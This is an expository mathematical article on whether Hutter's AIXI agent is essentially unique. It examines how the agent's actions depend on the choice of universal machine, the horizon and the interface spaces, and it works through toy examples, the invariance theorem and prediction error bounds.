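# Uniqueness and parameter dependence of AIXI: the universal machine, the horizon and the interface spaces

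## How AIXI is defined and where its free choices enter

AIXI is a mathematical definition of an agent that starts out knowing nothing about its environment and acts to maximize its expected reward. Marcus Hutter introduced it in 2000, in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, by combining two older theories. Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction, from the 1960s, predicts how a sequence will continue by considering every program that could have produced it and giving shorter programs more weight. Sequential decision theory, which goes back to John von Neumann and Richard Bellman, finds the best course of action for an agent that already knows the probabilities. AIXI uses Solomonoff's weights to supply those probabilities.

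No computer can carry out the full calculation, so AIXI serves mainly as a theoretical standard. For instance, it is the upper bound of the Legg-Hutter score, a formal measure of intelligence that *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes. Approximations of AIXI can be run, and Hutter reports in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) that one learned TicTacToe, Pacman and Kuhn poker by trial and error, without first being given the rules.

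Part of AIXI's appeal is that it seems to leave little to tune. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call it a "clean and nearly parameter-free description of general intelligence". It is only nearly parameter-free because someone must choose the universal machine, on which program lengths depend; the horizon, which is how far ahead the agent counts rewards; and the interface spaces, which are the sets of symbols that agent and environment exchange. If different choices led to agents that behave differently in ways that matter, the name AIXI would refer to a family of agents instead of a single one.

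### Agent, environment and value

The agent and environment take turns. In cycle $k$, the agent picks an action $a_k$, such as a limb movement, from a set $\mathcal{A}$. The environment then returns a percept $e_k = (o_k, r_k)$, which consists of an observation $o_k$, such as a camera image, from a set $\mathcal{O}$ and a numerical reward $r_k$ from a set $\mathcal{R}$. The history at the start of cycle $k$ is the sequence of all earlier actions and percepts, $a_1e_1\ldots a_{k-1}e_{k-1}$.

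A policy $\pi$ is a rule that gives the next action for every history. An environment $\nu$ is a rule that gives the probability of each possible next percept, given the history and the agent's latest action. Multiplying these probabilities over the cycles yields $\nu(e_{1:k}\,\|\,a_{1:k})$, the probability that the environment produces the percepts $e_1\ldots e_k$ when the agent takes the actions $a_1\ldots a_k$. The double bar marks the actions as inputs, to which $\nu$ assigns no probabilities. Environments must be chronological, meaning that no percept depends on a later action. A percept may depend on the whole past, and a situation need never occur twice.

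The value of a policy is the reward it can expect. For an agent that lives for $m$ cycles,

$$V_\nu^\pi := \sum_{e_{1:m}} (r_1+\cdots+r_m)\;\nu(e_{1:m}\,\|\,a_{1:m}),$$

where $\pi$ supplies the actions. An agent that knew the true environment $\mu$ could look for the policy with the highest value and follow it. Hutter gives this informed agent the name AI$\mu$ and regards it as ordinary decision theory. The difficulty starts when $\mu$ is unknown.

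### Environments that may fall silent

Ordinary probabilities for the next percept add up to one. Those of AIXI's environments may add up to less, and a probability assignment with this defect is a semimeasure. In symbols,

$$\nu(e_{1:k}\,\|\,a_{1:k}) \;\ge\; \sum_{e_{k+1}} \nu(e_{1:k+1}\,\|\,a_{1:k+1}).$$

Wyeth and Hutter give a small example with binary sequences and no actions. The empty sequence has probability 1, and every nonempty sequence of length $l$ has probability $2^{-l-1}$. The sequences "0" and "1" therefore have probability 1/4 each, so half of the probability is lost before the first symbol and none is lost after that.

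AIXI has to admit such environments because its hypotheses are programs, and a program may stop, or run forever without printing its next percept. No algorithm can list all the programs that avoid this and leave out the rest. AIXI therefore spreads its belief over the lower semicomputable environments, which an algorithm can list. These are the environments whose probabilities a program can approximate from below through a rising series of computable guesses.

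People disagree about what the missing probability means. One interpretation is that it is the chance that the interaction ends or the agent dies. Wyeth and Hutter think it is just as natural to interpret it as ignorance about what comes next. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, treat it mainly as a technical trick and say its interpretation doesn't matter.

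In practice, the standard definition of value treats missing probability as earning no reward. Wyeth and Hutter illustrate this with an environment in which action 1 always brings reward 1, while action 2 brings reward 2 with probability one half and otherwise ends the interaction with no reward. If successive rewards are weighted by 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, always choosing action 1 has value 1 and always choosing action 2 has value 2/3.

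### From programs to the formula

The definition of AIXI starts with a universal machine $U$, which can run any other machine's programs. Given a program $q$ and the actions $a_1\ldots a_m$, $U$ prints percepts $e_1\ldots e_m$, so each program is a complete deterministic hypothesis about how the environment responds.

Each program gets the weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$, where $\ell(q)$ is its length in bits. This is the probability of hitting on $q$ by tossing a fair coin for every bit, so each further bit halves the weight. Here the preference for simple hypotheses, Occam's razor, enters the definition. Adding the weights of all programs that answer given actions with given percepts produces the universal mixture:

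$$\xi(e_{1:m}\,\|\,a_{1:m}) := \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_{1:m})\,=\,e_{1:m}} 2^{-\ell(q)}.$$

AIXI needs no separate treatment of noisy environments, since a noisy environment is a mixture of deterministic ones. It also needs no separate learning mechanism, because a program drops out of the sum once the history contradicts it, and the agent divides its belief among the remaining programs in proportion to their weights.

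The agent plans backwards from the last cycle, $m$, where it has one action left and takes the one with the highest $\xi$-weighted reward. In cycle $m-1$ it cannot control the percept that follows its action, so it averages over percepts and maximises over actions, assuming that it will also act well in cycle $m$. Repeating this step back to the present cycle $k$ produces a chain of alternating maxima and sums. The maximum over $a_{k+1}$ must stand inside the sum over $e_k$, because the agent will have seen $e_k$ by the time it picks $a_{k+1}$.

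The agent aims to maximise the whole reward sum $r_k+\cdots+r_m$. Hutter gives the example of chess, where a player might receive a reward only for winning a game, so an agent that looked only one move ahead would play very badly.

Hutter (2009), in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence*, writes the result in one line. With $e$ for the pair of observation and reward, it reads

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{e_k}\;\max_{a_{k+1}}\sum_{e_{k+1}}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\;[\,r_k+\cdots+r_m\,]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_{1:m})\,=\,e_{1:m}} 2^{-\ell(q)}.$$

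All three free choices appear in this formula. The universal machine $U$ appears under the innermost sum and determines which programs reproduce a history and how long those programs are. The horizon $m$ determines where the chain ends and which reward is the last in the bracket. (Hutter also allows a horizon $m_k$ that changes with the agent's age, and later work often replaces the fixed end with discounting, which gives each cycle's reward its own weight.) The interface spaces appear under the operators, with every maximum taken over $\mathcal{A}$ and every outer sum over the percepts in $\mathcal{E} = \mathcal{O}\times\mathcal{R}$. The rewards in the bracket are also elements of $\mathcal{R}$.

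*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) assumes that $\mathcal{A}$, $\mathcal{E}$ and $m$ are finite and that rewards are non-negative and bounded, so that the formula makes sense without further argument. A finite $\mathcal{A}$ guarantees that some action attains the maximum. A finite $\mathcal{E}$ and bounded rewards guarantee that the averages exist, and a finite $m$ avoids taking a limit that might not exist.

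Finite action and percept spaces can still be very large. Hutter had in mind actions and percepts about $2^{16}$ bits long, a lifetime of about $2^{32}$ cycles, and some $2^{65536}$ possible action-percept pairs, far too many for the agent to try them all.

### A second way to obtain the mixture

The program sum is one of two standard constructions of $\xi$. The other begins with a list of all lower semicomputable environments and adds them up with weights:

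$$\xi(e_{1:m}\,\|\,a_{1:m}) := \sum_{\nu} w_\nu\,\nu(e_{1:m}\,\|\,a_{1:m}), \qquad w_\nu > 0,\quad \sum_\nu w_\nu \le 1.$$

The weights $w_\nu$ form the universal prior. The usual choice is $w_\nu = 2^{-K(\nu)}$, where the Kolmogorov complexity $K(\nu)$ is the length of the shortest program on $U$ that picks $\nu$ out of the list. Because $K(\nu)$ depends on $U$, so does this version of the definition. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, a 2025 paper on multi-agent learning, still presents complexity-based weights as the natural choice.

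In his 2000 paper, Hutter argued that the two constructions agree up to a constant factor because each dominates the other, meaning that it is at least some fixed positive multiple of the other on every history. Wood, Sunehag and Hutter (2011) proved a stronger result for sequences without actions in *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors*. Apart from the value on the empty sequence, the program sums obtained from all universal machines $U$ are exactly the weighted sums obtained from all lower semicomputable choices of weights.

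In the proof, every program for a universal machine consists of a codeword that names some other machine, followed by a program for that machine. Grouping programs by codeword turns the program sum into a weighted sum, in which a codeword of length $c$ contributes the weight $2^{-c}$. To prove the converse, one splits each weight into a sum of powers of one half, assigns each power a codeword of the matching length, and builds a universal machine that reads these codewords.

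Leike and Hutter use the same lemmas for environments with actions. They add that applying the two recipes to the same $U$ gives mixtures that are equivalent but not necessarily equal. So choosing a machine and choosing a prior are effectively the same free choice.

Wood and colleagues also showed that no universal mixture of sequences is a probability measure. For each program that prints a given string and continues, there is a slightly longer one that prints the same string and halts. The mixture therefore loses at least a fraction $c\cdot 2^{-K(n)}$ of its weight after a string of length $n$, for some constant $c>0$.

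### A two-cycle example

A toy mixture of three environments illustrates the formula. Each action and reward is 0 or 1, the observation is always blank, and the agent acts for two cycles, so $m=2$.

| Environment | Reward rule | Program length | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\nu_1$ | 1 whenever the current action is 0 | 2 bits | 1/4 |
| $\nu_2$ | 1 whenever the current action is 1 | 3 bits | 1/8 |
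| $\nu_3$ | 0 in cycle 1; in cycle 2, 1 if the first action was 1 | 2 bits | 1/4 |

Suppose the agent begins with action 0. If the reward is 1, only $\nu_1$ remains possible, so the agent repeats action 0 and ends with a total reward of 2, which contributes $2\cdot\tfrac14=\tfrac12$. If the reward is 0, $\nu_2$ and $\nu_3$ remain possible. The best next action is then 1, which earns a reward under $\nu_2$ and contributes $\tfrac18$. The expected total reward for starting with action 0 is therefore $\tfrac12+\tfrac18=\tfrac58$.

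Suppose it begins with action 1 instead. A reward of 1 now leaves only $\nu_2$, and repeating action 1 contributes $2\cdot\tfrac18=\tfrac14$. A reward of 0 leaves $\nu_1$ and $\nu_3$. Switching to action 0 earns a reward under both, which contributes $\tfrac14+\tfrac14=\tfrac12$, while staying with action 1 would contribute only $\tfrac14$. Action 1 is worth $\tfrac34$, and the agent chooses it. (Dividing by the total weight, $\tfrac58$, turns the two figures into expected rewards of 1 and 1.2. The AIXI formula omits this division because it never changes which action comes first.)

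A shorter horizon reverses the choice. With $m=1$, action 0 is worth $\tfrac14$ and action 1 only $\tfrac18$.

Changing the universal machine can also reverse the agent's first action. On another $U$ the program for $\nu_3$ may be longer. If it is 4 bits long, its weight falls to $\tfrac1{16}$, the value of action 1 drops to $\tfrac9{16}$, and the agent prefers action 0. The old and new mixtures differ by at most a factor of four on any history, yet they lead to opposite first actions. A constant factor like this does limited damage in Solomonoff's prediction problem, but an agent has to compare the values of its actions, and a modest factor can change which is higher when they are close. The real $\xi$ contains infinitely many environments, so a change in one weight will often matter less than it does here, but nothing in the formula prevents such a reversal.

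### Ties

If the program for $\nu_3$ takes 3 bits, both actions have value $\tfrac58$, so the formula doesn't determine which to take, even though $U$, $m$ and the interface spaces are all fixed. Hutter's 2000 paper suggests taking the action that comes first in alphabetical order, "for definiteness". *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) states the later convention that ties may be broken arbitrarily. Strictly, AIXI is therefore any policy that is optimal for $\xi$, and there may be several. The choice between tied actions doesn't affect the agent's expected reward under $\xi$, but it can lead to very different rewards in the true environment.

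Ties between actions make AIXI harder to approximate. Hutter wrote in 2009 and 2012 that the one-line formula makes the actions limit-computable, meaning that a program that keeps revising its guess would eventually settle on the right action. Leike and Hutter pointed out that detecting a tie is hard, even though breaking one is easy. For an agent with a finite lifetime, their general upper bound for exact optimality is one level above limit-computable in the standard hierarchy of incomputable problems. An agent that only has to come within some small $\varepsilon$ of the best value is limit-computable.

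### What Hutter claimed about the parameters

In the abstract of his 2000 paper, Hutter promised a "parameterless theory" of artificial intelligence, but right after the definition he granted that the model depends "(slightly)" on the choice of universal machine, since program length is fixed only up to an additive constant. The model also depends on the interface spaces, though Hutter expected no bias from sufficiently simple ones, such as all strings of length $2^{16}$. Taking all natural numbers as possible symbols would be ideal, but someone would first have to show that the maxima exist. Hutter called only the dependence on the horizon non-trivial. Apart from that and "unimportant details", he treated the agent as uniquely defined.

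Hutter's 2003 overview calls the theory "parameter-free" and "without adjustable parameters", then repeats the earlier reservations almost word for word. The two statements are easier to reconcile if the parameter he meant was $\mu$, the true environment, which an informed agent needs as an input and AIXI does not. Removing $\mu$ is a real gain, but it has no bearing on $U$, $m$ or the interface spaces, and the overview does not prove that the agent's actions depend only slightly on the machine.

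Hutter's 2009 list of open problems includes "Parameter dependence" as item 6d. He concedes there that AIXI is essentially unique only if it is essentially independent of its parameters, and adds, "I expect this to be true, but it has not been proven yet."

The entry comments on each parameter. Binary observations and actions would suffice, because the agent and environment can send anything more complicated bit by bit. One can let $m$ go to infinity for some special classes of environments, but the universal environment is not in any of them. For $U$, the entry only refers back to problem 4h, the search for "natural" universal machines or even a single best one.

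Hutter also ranked the 28 problems on the list. He placed 4h second in importance and first in difficulty. Problem 6d came last in importance and twenty-fourth in difficulty, which is odd because settling it requires an answer about $U$, and that answer depends entirely on 4h. The low rank of 6d makes sense for someone who already trusts that the dependence on $U$ is slight.

Hutter's 2012 survey still describes AIXI as "essentially uniquely defined". It lets the reader choose any finite interface spaces, any large finite lifetime and "any reasonable U", where U is the universal machine. The question of what makes a universal machine reasonable is close to the one that problem 4h had left open three years earlier.

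## What would have to be proved for AIXI to be essentially unique

Hutter's condition is that AIXI is essentially unique only if it is essentially independent of its parameters. Nobody can prove or refute this until "essentially" is defined. A strict definition would require two versions of AIXI to act alike in every situation, while a loose one would require only that they roughly agree on how to rank policies.

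### Grades of independence

Two universal machines $U$ and $U'$, with mixtures $\xi$ and $\xi'$, define AIXI policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ that can be compared directly. The same is true of the policies for two horizons $m$ and $m'$. Policies for two different interfaces can be compared only after a translation. For example, an agent with $2^{16}$ actions can be compared with an agent with binary actions if sixteen binary actions encode one large action, and if the percepts and the environment are recoded in the same way.

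| Grade | Two machines | Two horizons | Two interfaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical actions | On every history, the same actions are optimal for $\xi$ and $\xi'$ | The same, on every history shorter than both horizons | The same, after translation |
| Close values | In every computable environment, the values of $\pi$ and $\pi'$ differ by at most $\varepsilon$ | The same, with both agents' rewards counted over the same cycles | The same, with the environment translated for the second agent |
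| Long-run agreement | The share of cycles in which $\pi$ and $\pi'$ choose differently tends to zero | The same, for horizons that advance with the agent's age | The same, counted in whole translated actions |
| Same ranking | A policy that beats another by more than $\delta$ under $\xi$ also beats it under $\xi'$ | The same, for average reward per cycle up to $m$ and up to $m'$ | The same, for translated policies |

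One counterexample is enough to refute identical actions. The two-cycle toy mixture already fails this test, both for machines and for horizons.

Requiring only close values is hardly more lenient if the values have to be close in every computable environment. Hutter's 2003 overview has an example in which the first action decides whether the agent goes to "heaven" or "hell", where the reward in every cycle is 1 or 0 respectively. In one environment action 0 leads to heaven, and in another action 1 does. If $\pi$ and $\pi'$ start with different actions, then in either environment one of them gets total reward $m$ and the other gets 0.

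The trick also works at later cycles. Leike and Hutter, for another purpose, construct a computable environment that replays a history up to the cycle $k$ in which two policies first act differently, and from then on gives one policy a reward of 1 per cycle and the other 0. Without discounting, the gap in value is $m-k+1$. So if the values could differ by at most some constant $c$, however large $m$ was, the two agents could first act differently only in the last $c$ cycles.

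Hutter's response to the heaven and hell example was to count wrong decisions instead of lost rewards. He compared AIXI with the informed agent AI$\mu$, but the same count works for two versions of AIXI. Let $h_k$ be the history that $\pi$ has produced in the true environment $\mu$ by the start of cycle $k$. Long-run agreement then means

$$\frac{D_n}{n}\to 0,\qquad D_n := \mathbf{E}\big[\,\text{number of cycles } k\le n \text{ with } \pi(h_k)\neq\pi'(h_k)\,\big].$$

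A fatal first action now counts as one disagreement. This version tests the agents only on histories that $\pi$ produces, and $\pi$'s earlier actions may have trapped it in a part of the environment where all actions are equally good. A stronger theorem would cover the histories that any policy can produce.

One way to prove long-run agreement would be to show that AIXI eventually acts optimally in every computable environment, whichever universal machine it uses. Two agents with different machines would then both eventually do as well as possible from the situations they had reached. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* reports that researchers conjectured such a property, but that it fails for some universal priors.

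The ranking of policies matters because Hutter's 2003 overview uses it to define intelligence. One policy is at least as intelligent as another if its $\xi$-expected reward is at least as high on every history. Hutter described this order as free of parameters apart from the horizon, which is true only if changing $U$ does not change the order. Exact agreement on the ranking would be a very strong result, since identical rankings have the same policies at the top. The margin $\delta$ weakens this requirement. No policy beats $\pi'$ under $\xi'$, so none could beat it by more than $\delta$ under $\xi$, and each agent would score within $\delta$ of the best under the other's mixture. Because these scores are averages over environments, the agents could still differ greatly in any environment of small weight.

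### Why close mixtures can lead to different actions

A proof of any of these grades would probably start from the fact that $\xi$ and $\xi'$ dominate each other. The difficult step is deriving a result about actions from this relation between the mixtures.

Scale rewards so that values lie between 0 and 1, and suppose that under $\xi$ action 0 has value 0.501 and action 1 has value 0.499. Let $\rho$ be an environment in which action 1 earns 1 and action 0 earns nothing, and shift a little weight towards it:

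$$\xi' = 0.998\,\xi + 0.002\,\rho.$$

Leike and Hutter prove that a blend of this kind is again a universal mixture. Blending lowers the value of action 0 from 0.501 to $0.998\cdot0.501=0.499998$ and raises that of action 1 from 0.499 to $0.998\cdot0.499+0.002=0.500002$. The agent therefore switches from action 0 to action 1, although no probability has changed by more than 0.002. The maximising action is a discontinuous function of the mixture, because an arbitrarily small change can reverse the order of two values that are close enough.

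Hutter saw this problem in 2003 and suggested weighting each disagreement by the value lost. Under $\xi$, the switch loses only 0.002, and any two policies whose values differ by more than 0.004 keep their order. But 0.501 and 0.499 are averages over many environments. In the true environment, action 0 may earn 1 and action 1 may earn 0, in which case the switch loses the entire reward.

Dominance alone guarantees much less than this. If the compiler that runs programs for $U'$ on $U$ takes 300 bits, about 38 characters of text, then $\xi \ge 2^{-300}\,\xi'$ on every history. Since rewards are non-negative, the same inequality holds for the value of every policy. A policy worth 0.9 under $\xi'$ is therefore guaranteed a value of only $4.4\times10^{-91}$ under $\xi$, which is too small to be a useful bound.

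Nor is the weakness only in the bound. Adapting another of Leike and Hutter's constructions, let $\nu$ be an environment in which the first action $\alpha$ leads to heaven and the alternative $\beta$ to hell, and suppose that $\nu$ has weight $2^{-300}$ in $\xi$. Put

$$\xi' = 0.999\,\nu + 0.001\,\xi.$$

The two mixtures dominate each other, with constants 0.001 in one direction and $2^{-300}$ in the other. If under $\xi$ the best policy starting with $\alpha$ is worth 0.3 and the best one starting with $\beta$ is worth 0.6, then under $\xi'$ the same two policies are worth 0.9993 and 0.0006. The ranking reverses by a wide margin, and the optimal action changes from $\beta$ to $\alpha$.

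A predictor with a bad prior makes only a bounded number of extra mistakes before the data correct it, but an agent in $\nu$ makes its one important choice before it has any data. Leike and Hutter conclude that "there can be no invariance theorem for AIXI", and they support this with universal machines that make the agent follow almost any behaviour. A theorem about some restricted class of machines remains possible. Requiring short compilers would not be enough to guarantee identical actions, as the toy mixture shows.

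### Actions the agent does not take

Experience brings the mixtures' predictions only partly into agreement. Hutter's 2003 overview reports that $\xi$'s predictions converge to those of $\mu$ along the actual history, with probability one. This holds for every universal machine, so on a shared history $\xi$ and $\xi'$ come to predict nearly the same percepts for the actions the agent actually takes.

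To choose well, the agent also needs good predictions for the actions it does not take. Suppose that after a thousand cycles of action 0, both mixtures correctly assign it an expected reward of 0.6, but for the untried action 1 the first mixture gives 0.5 and the second 0.7. The first agent keeps taking action 0 and never gets the evidence that might change its estimate for action 1. The second agent tries action 1. From then on, each agent may predict the results of its own actions perfectly, and the two may still never agree about which action is better.

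Hutter calls an environment uniform if the prediction error for alternative actions is at most a constant times the error for the action taken. He says one can show that, for uniform environments and a bounded horizon, the share of AIXI's decisions that are mistakes, weighted by severity, tends to zero. That would help with long-run agreement, but he adds that some relevant environments are not uniform.

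### Whether the formula itself is the only reasonable one

So far the formula has stayed fixed while its parameters varied. Whether a reasonable designer would have to arrive at this formula is a separate question. AIXI could be insensitive to $U$ and still be only one of several good agents, or it could follow uniquely from axioms that leave $U$ open.

Even the bracketed reward sum is a choice. In their work on ignorance, Wyeth and Hutter replace it with a general utility function on histories, which need not involve rewards. They require the function to be continuous, meaning roughly that a long enough beginning of a history nearly determines its utility. Without continuity, there may be no optimal policy. For example, if pressing a button for the first time in cycle $n$ is worth $1-1/n$ and never pressing it is worth 0, pressing it one cycle later is always better.

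In 2009 Hutter knew of no convincing competitor to AIXI. He considered extending "prediction with expert advice", a method that makes no assumptions about the environment but guarantees good performance only relative to a given set of experts. He expected the extension to fail, and thought its failure would help show that AIXI is special. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) has since presented a different kind of alternative, AIQI, a universal agent that works with returns (the reward over the next $H$ cycles, rounded down to a multiple of $1/M$) and so has its own parameters, $H$ and $M$.

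The alternative closest to AIXI changes only the way actions enter the mixture. Hutter wrote in 2003 that he had been able to rule out every other option except this one. In the standard $\xi(e_{1:m}\,\|\,a_{1:m})$, actions are inputs, and no program has to explain them. One could instead apply Solomonoff's distribution to the whole sequence $a_1e_1a_2e_2\ldots$, as if the agent's actions were data like any other. Writing $M$ for that distribution and $h$ for the history so far, the prediction for the next percept comes from ordinary conditioning:

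$$M(e_k \mid h\,a_k) = \frac{M(h\,a_k\,e_k)}{M(h\,a_k)}.$$

Treating actions as inputs and conditioning on them can give actions different values. Suppose there are two equally likely worlds, a good one that gives reward 1 and a bad one that gives reward 0, whatever the agent does. The hypothesis for the good world assigns action 0 a probability of 0.9, and the hypothesis for the bad world assigns it 0.1. If actions are treated as inputs, both actions are worth 0.5. If the agent conditions on its action, choosing action 0 counts as evidence for the good world, so action 0 is worth 0.9 and action 1 is worth 0.1. The agent then picks action 0 even though the choice has no effect on the reward.

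Wyeth and Hutter (2025) develop this alternative, which they call joint AIXI, in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. They classify it as a form of evidential decision theory, which judges an action by what it indicates about the world, whereas causal decision theory judges an action by its effects. They study agents that are part of the world they reason about, and for such agents it is natural to explain actions and percepts with the same rules.

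Wyeth and Hutter also show that changing the universal machine does not turn standard AIXI into joint AIXI. Their example is an environment that returns each binary action as the reward. The standard mixture gives this environment a fixed positive weight, so the probability it assigns to the correct percepts never falls below that weight. Under the joint mixture, this probability goes to zero along some incomputable sequence of actions. The joint mixture therefore does not dominate the standard one, and no compiler constant relates them. They conjecture that the standard mixture does not dominate the joint one either.

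This doesn't prove that joint AIXI behaves badly, because the agent might never produce such a sequence of actions. When rescaled so that the probabilities of the next symbol always add up to one, the joint distribution learns every deterministic computable environment, whatever the actions, provided the percepts never stop. It is an open question whether anything similar holds for noisy environments.

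Another variant first turns every joint distribution into an environment and then mixes the environments. The resulting mixture dominates both the standard and the joint mixture, and in the example above it would again value both actions at 0.5. A version in Hutter's 2005 book tries to condition on the agent's intended future actions as well, but Wyeth and Hutter report, in an unpublished result, that it violates the conditions for a chronological environment. They take the technical difficulties of joint AIXI to justify Hutter's decision to treat actions as inputs. These difficulties are a good reason to prefer the standard mixture, but they don't prove that every alternative fails.

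### Deriving AIXI from principles

One way to prove that AIXI is essentially unique would be to characterise it axiomatically, by giving a list of requirements that only AIXI meets. Hutter included this among his open problems in 2009 and ranked it second in difficulty. He had little to start from. For example, the optimal value is a convex function of the mixture, but he noted that this property is neither deep nor specific to AIXI.

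Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, made the most direct attempt. They place four demands on an agent's outward behaviour and derive its inner workings from them, first for prediction:

- Computability: the agent must state its guess as a program for a given reference machine. This makes programs the hypotheses.
- Rationality: its choices among bets must be consistent. If it accepts two bets, it accepts their sum and any positive multiple of either, and it never refuses a sure gain. A separation theorem from functional analysis then yields non-negative weights $p_j$ such that the agent accepts a bet paying $r_j$ in case $j$ whenever $\sum_j p_j r_j>0$. In other words, it acts as if it had probabilities.
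- Indifference: before any data arrive, its choice between programs depends only on their length and on the rewards at stake. Treating both values of each bit alike gives a program of length $\ell$ the weight $2^{-\ell}$.
- Time consistency: an observation that agrees with the chosen program's output doesn't change the choice. This forces the agent to update by conditional probability.

Together these give Solomonoff induction, and Sunehag and Hutter argue that all of them are needed to determine the procedure. For AIXI, they replace computable sequences with computable environments, and the agent picks the policy with the highest weighted reward.

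The derivation assumes much of what a uniqueness proof would have to establish. It takes as given the reference machine, the finite alphabets and the reward structure, which includes the horizon. It also defines environments as taking actions as inputs, which excludes joint AIXI without argument. The rationality theorem further assumes that the stakes shrink to zero for environments far down the list, which the paper calls somewhat restrictive. Without that assumption, recovering ordinary probabilities requires an additional monotonicity condition.

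The principle of indifference reintroduces the choice of machine. Sunehag and Hutter illustrate this with a box that holds an apple, an orange or a carrot. If the code first separates fruit from vegetables and then apples from oranges, indifference at each step gives the carrot a probability of 1/2. If each object has its own letter in a three-letter alphabet, the carrot gets 1/3. The principle applies equally well to both codes, so it gives no basis for choosing between them.

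They answer this by allowing only codes that come from universal machines. The weights from a universal machine are at least a constant multiple of those from any other computable code, so the weights from two such machines agree up to a constant factor. In the examples above, this kind of agreement was not enough to fix the agent's actions.

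## What changing the universal machine does to prediction

Agreement up to a constant factor is worth much more to a predictor that has no influence on what it sees. Such a predictor reads symbols $x_1x_2\ldots$ from a finite alphabet and, before each one, gives every possible next symbol a probability. An unknown computable probability measure $\mu$ generates the sequence. Leaving the actions out of the universal mixture gives $\xi(x_{1:n})$, the total weight of the programs whose output begins with $x_1\ldots x_n$. The prediction for the next symbol is

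$$\xi(x_t\mid x_{<t}) = \frac{\xi(x_{1:t})}{\xi(x_{<t})},$$

where $x_{<t}$ stands for all the symbols before $x_t$. In this setting one can put a number on the cost of changing the universal machine.

### Invariance and mutual dominance

The Kolmogorov complexity $K_U(x)$ of a string $x$ is the length of the shortest program that makes $U$ print it. According to the invariance theorem, for any two universal machines $U$ and $U'$ there is a constant $c$ such that, for every string $x$,

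$$K_U(x)\le K_{U'}(x)+c.$$

The proof uses a compiler, which is a codeword that makes $U$ run whatever follows it as a program for $U'$. Such a codeword exists because $U$ can run the programs of any other machine. Let $c$ be its length, and let $p$ be the shortest program that prints $x$ on $U'$. The compiler followed by $p$ prints $x$ on $U$ and is $c$ bits longer than $p$, so the complexity of $x$ on $U$ is at most $c$ bits greater than on $U'$. A compiler in the other direction, of length $c'$, gives the reverse bound, so the two complexities differ by at most the larger of $c$ and $c'$.

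The same compiler proves that the mixtures $\xi$ and $\xi'$ of the two machines dominate each other. Each program $p$ whose output on $U'$ begins with $x$ has a counterpart on $U$ of length $c+\ell(p)$, and different programs have different counterparts. Adding up only these counterparts gives

$$\xi(x)\;\ge\;\sum_{p} 2^{-(c+\ell(p))}\;=\;2^{-c}\,\xi'(x).$$

Swapping the machines gives $\xi'(x)\ge 2^{-c'}\xi(x)$. According to *Realism about the external world* (2026), researchers in algorithmic information theory usually respond to this result by treating the choice of machine as largely insignificant and proving theorems that hold for every universal machine.

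These theorems also cover every choice of lower semicomputable prior weights, because Wood and colleagues showed that the program sums and the weighted sums define the same class of mixtures. They also found that a strictly larger class has the dominance property. Their example starts from a semimeasure that dominates all the lower semicomputable ones. They change it to give the first symbols 0 and 1 probability 1/2 each, and halve its values on all longer strings. The result still dominates every lower semicomputable semimeasure, but it loses no probability at the first symbol, whereas every universal mixture loses some. Proofs that universal prediction converges use only dominance, so they apply to this larger class as well. Wood and colleagues left open whether universal mixtures have any advantage over the other members of the class.

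### What a switch costs

Let $s_t$ be the squared distance between the predicted and the true probabilities of the next symbol,

$$s_t := \sum_a \big(\xi(a\mid x_{<t})-\mu(a\mid x_{<t})\big)^2.$$

Hutter (2006), in *On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction*, gives the following bound for weights $w_\mu=2^{-K(\mu)}$:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\mathbf{E}[s_t]\;\le\;\ln\frac1{w_\mu}\;=\;K(\mu)\ln 2 .$$

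The expectation is over sequences drawn from $\mu$. The proof first bounds $s_t$ above by the relative entropy, which is the $\mu$-expected value of $\ln\big(\mu(x_t\mid x_{<t})/\xi(x_t\mid x_{<t})\big)$. The logarithms add, so the sum over the first $n$ symbols is the expected value of $\ln\big(\mu(x_{1:n})/\xi(x_{1:n})\big)$. By dominance, $\xi(x_{1:n})\ge w_\mu\,\mu(x_{1:n})$, so this logarithm is at most $\ln(1/w_\mu)$ for every $n$. Since the total stays finite over an infinite sequence, the errors tend to zero with probability one.

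Suppose we replace $U$ with $U'$ and the compiler takes 300 bits. The complexity of $\mu$ then rises by at most 300, so the bound rises by at most $300\ln 2\approx 208$, however long the sequence is.

For a binary sequence with $K(\mu)=1000$, the bound rises from 693 to 901. A prediction that is off by 0.1 contributes 0.02 to the sum, so the expected number of predictions at least this far off is at most about 34,700 on the first machine and 45,100 on the second. In a sequence of a billion symbols, the difference of 10,400 is about one prediction in 100,000.

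The bound limits the error on average, but large overshoots are very unlikely. *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (Hutter, 2007) reports that when error is measured by Hellinger distance, which compares square roots of probabilities, the chance of exceeding $\ln(1/w_\mu)$ by more than $b$ is at most about $e^{-b/2}$, or roughly one in 22,000 for $b=20$.

Measuring error by log loss gives a bound that needs no averaging. The log loss of a prediction is $-\log_2$ of the probability it gave to the symbol that occurred, so a predictor using $\xi$ has total log loss $-\log_2\xi(x_{1:n})$ on $x_{1:n}$. By mutual dominance, this total is never more than 300 bits above that of a predictor using $\xi'$, on any sequence, even one that no computable measure could plausibly have generated. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, proves more generally that, on every sequence, a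 mixture's total log loss exceeds that of any predictor in it by at most $-\log_2$ of that predictor's weight.

The guarantee also extends to decisions, provided that they don't affect the sequence. Someone deciding each morning whether to carry an umbrella is in this position. Suppose each decision costs between 0 and 1, depending on the symbol that follows, and write $L_\xi$ and $L_\mu$ for the expected total losses of someone who relies on $\xi$ and someone who knows $\mu$. Hutter shows that

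$$\sqrt{L_\xi}\;\le\;\sqrt{L_\mu}+\sqrt{2\ln(1/w_\mu)} .$$

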